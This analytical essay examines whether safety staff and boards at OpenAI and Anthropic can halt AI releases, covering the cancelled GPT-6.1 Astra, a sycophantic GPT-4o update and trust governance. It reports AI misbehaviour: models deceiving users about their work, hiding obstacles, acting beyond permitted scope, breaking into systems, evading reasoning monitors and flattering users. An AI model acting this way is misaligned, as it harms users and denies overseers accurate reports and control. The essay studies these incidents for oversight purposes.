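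OpenAI then had to decide when the safeguards were good enough. In one set of tests, attackers tried to trick the models into helping with forbidden hacking. Astra refused 91.5% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 59%. Another test, based on the Hugging Face attack, gave the models very hard tasks and an opportunity to break into the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in 56% of the time, while Astra never did.

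These are large improvements, but OpenAI added a qualification to the system card on 9 September, six days after the release. It said that passing the alignment tests without failures did not establish that Astra would be reliable in other settings, and that readers should take into account signs that the model recognised when it was being tested. The people who approved the release may well have known this already, but customers who read the card on the first day saw a less cautious version.

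OpenAI wrote that the new security requirements had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figure. It also warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt customers' legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security, and expected more interruptions at launch than it wanted in the long run.

The warning came from OpenAI's tests and experts, but the company has not disclosed who acted on it or who approved the release. An official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the White House of the delay. Published information does not show whether the Safety and Security Committee asked for the delay, approved it or only heard about it.

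The stop in training did not last long. On 28 August OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra, while still holding back some smaller experiments. Four days later it publicly placed the current version in the Critical class. In the second half of September it again paused training of its most advanced models. According to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, the company had just disclosed that some of its agents had exceeded their instructions, for example by getting into government websites without authorisation. It promised to resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

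A second pause within about a month could mean that OpenAI's managers had become more willing to stop, or that they had made the conditions for restarting in August too lenient. OpenAI might settle this by publishing when each disclosed incident happened and which of the August safeguards were in place at the time.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October in ChatGPT and Codex, its tool for programmers. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. On 28 September the company called off the launch because its researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, according to the Wall Street Journal report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026).

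Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model had become more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and did not always tell users truthfully what it had or hadn't done. She said it was also worse at staying within the task the user had approved, which OpenAI calls "scope authorization". It would go ahead without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

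Jain told the Associated Press that OpenAI had to balance the model's greater persistence against unauthorised behaviour, and that this version "didn't quite meet the bar". For example, a persistent agent asked to tidy a folder of invoices might find one it can't open, look for a password in the user's email, use it, and then report only that it had finished. Most of what makes such an agent dangerous also makes it useful, because users want an agent that keeps trying when it runs into a problem.

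The Journal wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release, but the Associated Press described it as a delay. Gangwar (2026) noted in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* that the company could still launch the model later. OpenAI told the Journal that it would concentrate on making future models safer. It published a system card for GPT-6.1 Terra, another model in the series, on 26 October and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation.

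Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reviewed the system card and found that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work, which the card covers in a section called "Blocker Deception". GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz argued that similar scores might mean OpenAI was losing ground, because he expects test results to become more misleading as models improve.

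OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these results, and GPT-6.2 Astra's fault in November could have been slight even if GPT-6.1 Astra's in September was severe. But the company has not published GPT-6.1 Astra's scores beside those of the models before and after it, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra was much more honest than the cancelled model or whether OpenAI accepted roughly the same fault in November that it had refused in September.

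This is the best evidence that safety staff at an AI company can affect a release. Researchers gave specific reasons for objecting to a launch that was days or weeks away, and the launch did not happen. Jain explained the decision publicly, but it isn't clear from her interview whether she made it, recommended it or only announced it. Nobody has disclosed what the Safety Advisory Group recommended, whether Sam Altman wanted to go ahead, or whether the board's committee took part.

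OpenAI has not said what the cancellation cost. It probably cost less than holding back GPT-6 Astra for good would have, because customers already had several new models to try. Astra had been on sale for less than four weeks, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before.

### GPT-4o and a week of testing

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July The Washington Post reported, relying mostly on unnamed sources, that safety staff had been under pressure to fit their tests into about a week to meet the launch date. OpenAI had sent invitations to a launch party before the tests were finished. The company replied that it had not cut corners, but accepted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. One member of the testing team told the paper that a week had been enough for the tests but the timing was squeezed.

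The results, which OpenAI published that August, gave no formal reason to stop the release. The company rated GPT-4o a borderline medium risk for persuasion and a low risk in the other three categories it tracked, and its rules at the time allowed the release of models rated medium or below. The complaint is about what a longer test might have found. Nobody is publicly known to have recommended a delay and been overruled, so the case is stronger evidence that the search for dangers was weak than that OpenAI overrode an attempt to stop the release.

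OpenAI's board formed its safety committee two weeks after the launch, so it could not have used the committee to stop the release. The full board could have intervened, but there is no public account of what management told it about the schedule.

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI. Their 16-year-old son had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, and they alleged, among other things, that OpenAI had rushed GPT-4o's safety testing. OpenAI denied responsibility for his death. Whatever the outcome, a manager who wants to shorten a safety test now has to consider how the decision would look in court.

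### The update that flattered its users

In April 2025, the people who noticed a problem with an update to GPT-4o spoke up before OpenAI launched it. The update drew more heavily on users' feedback, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like answers that agree with them, and the updated model turned out to be sycophantic. A week after the release, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledged that the model had not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

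The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* quotes the company as saying it went ahead "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model".

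The company released the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April. Withdrawal was relatively easy because an earlier version of the model was available to replace it. But by then, people had been getting advice from the updated model for three days without knowing that anything was wrong with it.

OpenAI called the launch a mistake and changed its rules to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if it could not measure them well or the product did well in user trials. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add tests for sycophancy, and let some volunteers try models before wider release.

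The new rule addressed the weakness that had let the update through. Before it, testers who felt uneasy had only that feeling to set against a chart, and a company full of engineers will usually go with the chart. Seventeen months later, deception was one of the two reasons Jain gave for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. The rule may have helped, though by then OpenAI could also measure deception, so the researchers did not have to rely on a feeling. A list of reasons to block a launch also doesn't settle who may use them, and OpenAI did not name the person who had weighed the testers' unease against the users' ratings.

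The board's committee could already delay releases by then, but it is not publicly known whether anyone told it about the testers' concern. Management briefs the committee on major releases, and an update to an existing model might not have counted as one.

### An adult mode for ChatGPT

OpenAI also has a council of outside experts on well-being, which can advise on a product but not block it. In March 2026 the company indefinitely halted a plan to let ChatGPT hold sexually explicit conversations. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report, explains that OpenAI wanted long-term research on how intimate chats with AI affect people. The Daily Perspective's *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode, pivoting away from consumer gambles* (2026) adds that advisers had warned of a "suicide coach" and that the age-checking system made too many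 errors.

The evidence is too thin to show that the council, which had no formal power, stopped the product. The account of the advisers' warning is second-hand. Staff and investors had also objected, and OpenAI was dropping other side projects at the time, so it might have halted the plan without the council's advice.

### Influence, agreement or a cheap decision

People who think safety staff have real influence can cite two OpenAI decisions. The company launched in April 2025 despite its testers' doubts, but did not launch in September 2026 when its researchers expressed doubts. By then the staff had better measurements, a rule that recognised their kind of objection, and a summer of incidents that showed what could go wrong.

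OpenAI's executives may simply have agreed with the staff. Altman had joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown before OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, and nobody has reported that he or any other executive argued for launching it. If Jain's team convinced him, the staff had valuable influence, but we would still know little about what they could do if he disagreed.

If executives were also worried about a launch, its cancellation is only weak evidence that the safety staff could stop one against the executives' wishes. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose we start out 50% confident that the staff have this power, and the company then cancels a launch that worried the executives too. If the probability of cancellation was 90% with such power and 80% without it, our confidence should rise to only about 53% (0.9 ÷ 1.7). If the executives had badly wanted to launch, the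 probabilities might have been 60% and 10%, and a cancellation would have raised our confidence to about 86% (0.6 ÷ 0.7). All the publicly known stops may have been of launches that the executives were also worried about.

OpenAI may also have had little to lose by stopping. It announced the end of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington, while politicians and the public were demanding that the companies control their agents. A launch that week would have been awkward. An agent that misreports its own work is also a poor product as well as a dangerous one, so a sales manager might have objected to it too. Both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares in 2026, so a delay would have hurt them more than usual, but a scandal would have done more damage.

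This explanation fits GPT-6.1 Astra better than it fits the August slowdown. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI slowed down just after Anthropic had insisted that its own safeguards were good enough to continue. OpenAI therefore risked falling behind its closest rival. Anthropic, Google and Meta all announced updates to their leading models the week GPT-6 Astra came out, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI had also given up research time on its largest training run. But another break-in like the one at Hugging Face could have been far more damaging than a few weeks' delay.

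Anthropic's motive for limiting the release of Mythos is harder to judge. The model mainly endangered people who weren't Anthropic's customers, so the company had less commercial reason to hold it back than OpenAI had with a model that misled its own users. That is some evidence that someone was really concerned about safety, though the limited release also brought publicity and useful partners.

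On balance, executives seem to have accepted the 2026 stops because their staff had found serious problems and outside pressure made those problems hard to ignore. The staff clearly mattered, since without their tests there would have been no stops to accept. But the public evidence doesn't show that the staff or a board committee could have stopped a chief executive who was determined to launch.

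We also can't learn much from knowing of three stops but only two releases that went ahead despite warnings or haste. A company has good reason to announce that it stopped a dangerous model. When it overrules a warning, the public usually finds out only if an employee talks to a journalist or the product visibly fails.

### The disclosures that would help

OpenAI could most usefully disclose what management intended before it heard the warning. The launch date that executives had approved for GPT-6.1 Astra, and any objections they made to cancelling the launch, would show whether the staff changed a decision or confirmed one. OpenAI should also have a written record of what the Safety Advisory Group recommended. Publishing that record with the name of whoever made the final decision would show whether the group called for a stop or left executives to order one.

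The companies could also publish what they expected each stop to cost. An estimate made before the decision would be better than one made afterwards, when the company might be tempted to make the sacrifice look large. Altman's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra would be less impressive if the finance staff had told him it would cost almost nothing than if they had told him it would cost billions.

To show whether the standard held, OpenAI would need to release the cancelled model's results on the tests it gave GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. It could do this without revealing how it trained any of the three models.

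Finally, each company could publish each year how many times management released a model that its safety staff had recommended holding, and how many times the staff or the board's committee succeeded in having one held. Even without the models' names, these counts would supply the cases that are now missing, though a count of zero might only mean that the staff had given up objecting.

The table sets out the public evidence on the five better-documented cases. No board committee is publicly known to have imposed the outcome against management's wishes in any of them.

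| Case | What was found | Who raised it | Who decided | Cost | What happened next | Still undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, withheld April 2026 | Unusual skill at finding security flaws | No one publicly named | Anthropic; by policy, ordinarily the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | About two months of general sales; amount unknown | Public version with safeguards on 9 June | What staff, executives and directors each recommended |
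| GPT-6 Astra, slowed August 2026 | Could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems | OpenAI's testers and experts | OpenAI; no person or body named | Two weeks of some training, longer for the largest run; "great cost" to research | Release with limits on 3 September; another training pause later that month | Who ordered and lifted the stops, and the committee's part |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, cancelled September 2026 | More deception, and more action without permission, than in GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's researchers | OpenAI; Saachi Jain gave the reasons | A planned October launch; amount unknown | GPT-6.2 Astra in November | Its test scores, and whether executives had wanted to launch |
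| GPT-4o, released May 2024 | Borderline medium risk for persuasion, within the rules | Staff complained of rushed testing | OpenAI; no person or body named | None from delay, since the launch date held | Press reports in July, a lawsuit in 2025 | Whether anyone asked for more time, and what the board knew |
| GPT-4o update, released April 2025 | Behaviour that felt "slightly off"; later, clear sycophancy | Expert testers | OpenAI; no person or body named | Three days of bad advice to users, then a withdrawal | New rules allowing unmeasured problems to block a launch | Who set aside the testers' unease, and whether the committee heard of it |

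## Can the authority be removed or rewritten?

No board committee is publicly known to have blocked a model its chief executive was determined to release, so nobody knows what would happen to one that did. The directors who went furthest in defying an AI chief executive were at OpenAI in 2023, and three of the four lost their seats within a week. The right to block a release does little if the people who use it lose their positions, or if management can change the rule afterwards. People who expect to lose their jobs over a refusal may also never refuse.

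### Five days in November 2023

On the morning of Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board had six members. Two were Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president. The others were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three people who did not work there: Helen Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley. Those four dismissed Altman, whose word they no longer trusted, and removed Brockman as chair. Brockman resigned the same day.

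Investors pressed the directors over the weekend to take Altman back. On Sunday night the directors instead named Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, as the new interim chief executive. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors to keep a seat.

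The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't run the company without its staff, and Microsoft had made it easy for the staff to leave together. Many employees also had money at stake because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The directors explained almost nothing about the dismissal, which gave employees little reason to side with them.

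A board that blocked a model might fare better than one that dismissed its chief executive. A few weeks' delay would threaten the value of employees' shares much less than the loss of a popular chief executive, and the safety staff might publicly support the board. But if the chief executive defied the order, the board's last resort would still be dismissal, and since 2023 both directors and chief executives have had reason to doubt that it would work.

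OpenAI's 2025 restructuring strengthened its directors' formal position. The OpenAI Foundation can now appoint and remove every director of the company, as Stokel-Walker noted, so investors can't vote out a board for holding back a model. But the Foundation still can't stop employees from leaving for a rival with enough computing power to employ them.

### Google's and Axon's councils

An outside council is weaker still, because a company can close one as easily as it set one up. Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. Its eight members were to meet four times that year. One was Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against her appointment because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro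 Acquisti, declined to serve. Google closed the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before it had met.

Google closed the council before it had given any advice, so the episode is better evidence that such councils are fragile than that companies close them for disagreeing.

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, is a closer test. In 2019 it followed its ethics board's advice not to put facial recognition on its cameras. In May 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against a small trial in which police would fly drones armed with Tasers. On 2 June, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much larger plan that included stationing such drones in schools. Within days, nine board members had resigned and Axon had paused the project.

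The resignations probably helped persuade Axon to pause the plan, though many other people had criticized it and Axon might have paused it anyway. But advisers can resign only once, and Axon later set up a new advisory council whose members it chose itself.

### Disbanded teams and dismissed researchers

Safety staff have more influence over a release than outside advisers do, but management can reorganise them whenever it likes. OpenAI has often changed its safety groups:

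- It formed the Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it.
- The AGI Readiness team advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for very capable AI. OpenAI closed it in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, left.
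- OpenAI formed the Mission Alignment team in September 2024 to promote the company's mission, and broke it up in February 2026.
- In 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team too, which OpenAI disputes.

When he left, Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI moved many people from these groups to other teams and argued that spreading safety work through the company would make it more effective.

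None of these teams had a veto to lose. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after at least three of the four changes, so its safety staff still had some influence. But the Superalignment team's experience is a warning that a company can promise a team resources and leave its title and duties unchanged, yet give it too little computing power to do the work.

Dismissing individual researchers is a more direct threat. On 9 October 2026, eleven days after the cancellation, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts that month in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns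 or speaking out".

The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. According to Korbak, the company objected to how Korbak had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, although talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what OpenAI said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't judge this dispute without seeing the policies and the messages. An AI company must protect its secrets, and working on safety doesn't entitle anyone to ignore the rules. But a company can enforce a rule strictly against an awkward employee while overlooking the same conduct in others. It would help to know how OpenAI treated other employees who shared similar information with outsiders.

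Whoever is right, the remaining staff have to guess how much they may tell an evaluator, and saying little is safest. That could make the assessors OpenAI let in in November less useful, because they depend on employees to tell them where to look.

### How Anthropic replaced its pause commitment

A company can also keep its safety staff but change the rule they enforce. Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models unless it had adequate safeguards. On 24 February 2026, it replaced that policy with one that separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. It expects to carry out the plans whatever its rivals do, but says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

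Anthropic based the change on what it calls a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on every developer, so one company's pause does not make the world safe. If a careful developer stopped while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. A promise to pause even if others don't could therefore leave the world less safe. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that it wouldn't help anyone for the company to stop training models.

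Critics answered that a promise to pause matters only when it is hard to keep, and that Anthropic had dropped its promise before that point. Chris Painter of METR raised a different concern with TIME, that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually without ever causing alarm.

Anthropic's argument is strong against a pause of several years but much weaker against a short one. A company that stopped for several years would probably no longer be a leading developer. But in 2026 Anthropic kept a model from the public for about two months and OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, and both remained among the leaders. Critics can fairly ask why Anthropic didn't limit its old promise to a pause of, say, 90 days instead of dropping it.

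The remaining commitments to delay apply only to a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
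| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | To delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good |

In the first case, Anthropic's promise stops applying if a rival catches up. In the second, the promise doesn't apply if even one rival is careless. Anthropic decides whether either situation exists, and it warns that it will often lack the information to tell. In any other situation, it may pause but doesn't have to.

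The board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before changing the policy. The previous version had the same rule, so the February rewrite needed the board's approval but not the trustees' consent. Under the current rules, the trustees must approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk, but the board could abolish that requirement after only consulting them. If they objected, their remedy would be to replace some of the directors.

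Anthropic must publish a new version, with a list of the changes, no later than the day it takes effect, so outsiders can see a rewrite but get no time to object. On 14 May 2025, for example, the company dropped protection against sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 security standard, eight days before it first applied the standard to a model. Anthropic argued that the dangers in question did not depend much on insiders stealing a model. That may well be true, but the company will find it hard to convince anyone that the timing was a coincidence.

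Revisions can strengthen the rules as well as weaken them. Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026, and one of those changes gave the trustees their power over outside reviews. If any change that weakened a safeguard took effect only 60 days after publication, the company could still make improvements like that one, but management could not relax a rule in order to release a model the following week.

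### Who could overrule Anthropic's trustees

The trust's power to choose most of the directors is the main protection against a board that weakens the rules. Anthropic has insulated this power well from outside investors. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, but *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that their shares carry no vote on general matters.

The seven co-founders have far more power. Since the share offering in November 2026, a company they jointly own has held a single share with 50.1% of the general vote and no claim on profits. The ordinary shares have the rest of the vote. The general vote elects three of the seven directors, so the founders can fill those seats without anyone else's support. The trust elects the other four.

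On paper, the trust can outvote the founders four to three. But Zinner and Sharma both noted that one of the trust's four seats requires an additional approval. If the trustees' candidate could not get that approval and the seat stayed empty, the trust and the founders would have three directors each.

The trustees also depend on one another. Existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote and must give notice to the board's nominating committee, whose members include Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder. The notice gives management time to lobby, but not a veto. Each trustee serves a one-year term that can be renewed without limit, so a trustee who wants to confront the company needs colleagues who will still vote for reappointment the following year.

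The terms for changing the trust could matter more than any of this. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), a supermajority of stockholders could amend the trust without the trustees' consent. This was meant as a "failsafe" against trustees who misused their power, and the required majority would grow over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that nobody could assess the failsafe without knowing how large a majority it required, and that a few large investors might reach it easily. As late as October 2026, loops found no way in the company's charter for shareholders to override the trust, and concluded that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which was still secret.

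Anthropic filed the agreement later that month. Mowshowitz concluded in a summary of the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees other than the co-founders receive special shares that let them vote only on limited matters. Before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) carried a report that these shares would break ties on some corporate issues.

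If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's rules formally allow something much like what happened at OpenAI. In 2023 OpenAI's employees helped restore a chief executive by threatening to leave, and Anthropic's employees could do the same by voting with the founders. Supporters of the arrangement can reply that somebody must be able to remove bad trustees, and that requiring two groups to agree is better than leaving it to one. Many employees also joined Anthropic because they cared about safety, and might side with the trustees. But they now own shares in a listed company, and a long delay could cost each of them a lot of money.

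Few outsiders could sue to enforce the trust agreement. Sharma explains that shareholders can do so only if they hold at least 10% of the relevant voting power for a year before suing and throughout the lawsuit. Anthropic has roughly 17 billion shares, at least a third of which have no general vote. At the offer price of $83, a tenth of the rest would cost up to about $90 billion. The trustees, the company and the founders can also enforce the agreement, but if all three chose to ignore part of it, only a group of very large investors could sue to enforce it.

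The founders' control has limits too. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that if most of the founders can't agree, their share votes in the same proportions as the public's. The founders' share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. After that, no single holder would have a majority of the general vote. For now, anyone relying on the trust to stop a dangerous release is also relying on the founders not to fight the trust.

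### Protecting the people who say no

Several kinds of protection could make it safer for someone to refuse. AI companies have adopted some, but rarely for the people most likely to find a problem.

| Protection | Who has it | Main weakness | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed terms | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group; Anthropic's trustees | One year is short, and someone else decides on renewal | Members who opposed a release are reappointed as often as others |
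| Removal only for cause | Anthropic's founders, within the company that holds their special share | No AI company is known to give it to its head of safety | An attempted removal fails because the company can't prove misconduct |
| Agreement with an attorney general | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI must give notice of changes but does not need consent | The attorney general objects to a change and OpenAI withdraws it |
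| Whistleblower law | Safety staff at large developers in California | It covers only certain reports to certain people | Employees who report serious dangers keep their jobs or win in court |
| Published reasons for an override | No body in full; OpenAI promises to explain major releases | The explanation need not name who overruled whom | A company discloses an override before the release |

Anthropic's founders have some of the strongest protection in the table. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a republished Reuters report, lists the ways a founder can lose a place in the company that holds their share: quitting Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares, or being removed for "cause". Colleagues could not remove a founder merely because they dislike the founder's opinion.

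An AI company could give its head of safety similar terms. A three-year contract that only the board's committee could end early, and only for misconduct, would remove the most obvious threat. It would also make it harder to replace someone honest but bad at the job, so the committee would need a way to end the contract for poor performance without letting the chief executive decide what counts as poor performance. The contract should also guarantee a budget for staff and computing power.

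KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's directors will also move to longer, staggered three-year terms once the founders' special share is gone. Shareholders would then need at least two annual elections to replace most of the board. Under Delaware law they can generally remove directors on a staggered board only for cause, unless the company's charter provides otherwise. The trust's power to remove its own directors may be such an exception.

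Most safety staff have to rely on the law. California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. If an employee sues and shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. This heavy burden should make a company's lawyers cautious.

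However, the law's list of recipients doesn't include outside evaluators such as METR. An employee who tells METR about a danger may have less protection than one who tells a manager, even if METR is in a better position to act on it. California could close this gap by adding evaluators that the company has let in to the list.

Anthropic's shares are now listed, so the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects its employees when they report suspected fraud on shareholders. This might help someone who believes the company has misled investors about its safeguards, but it would do little for someone who thinks a model is too dangerous to release even though the company has described it accurately.

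People may also keep quiet after they leave. In May 2024, Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise not to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the demand and released former employees from the promise. Anthropic's policy now rules out agreements that could discourage people from raising safety concerns in public, though its board could change that rule, like any other part of the policy.

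Nobody can tell how well these protections work until someone has needed them, so a committee that has refused nothing in ten years has not tested its independence. The useful evidence is what happens to people after they object. A company could count how many employees who recommended holding a model were still in their jobs a year later, and compare them with colleagues doing similar work. Suppose 20% of safety staff normally leave each year, but five of the ten who objected to a release left within a year. If objecting made no difference and departures were independent, five or more would leave only about 3% of the time. Some of them might have resigned in frustration, so the company would also need to ask why they left, and have someone other than their former managers collect the answers.
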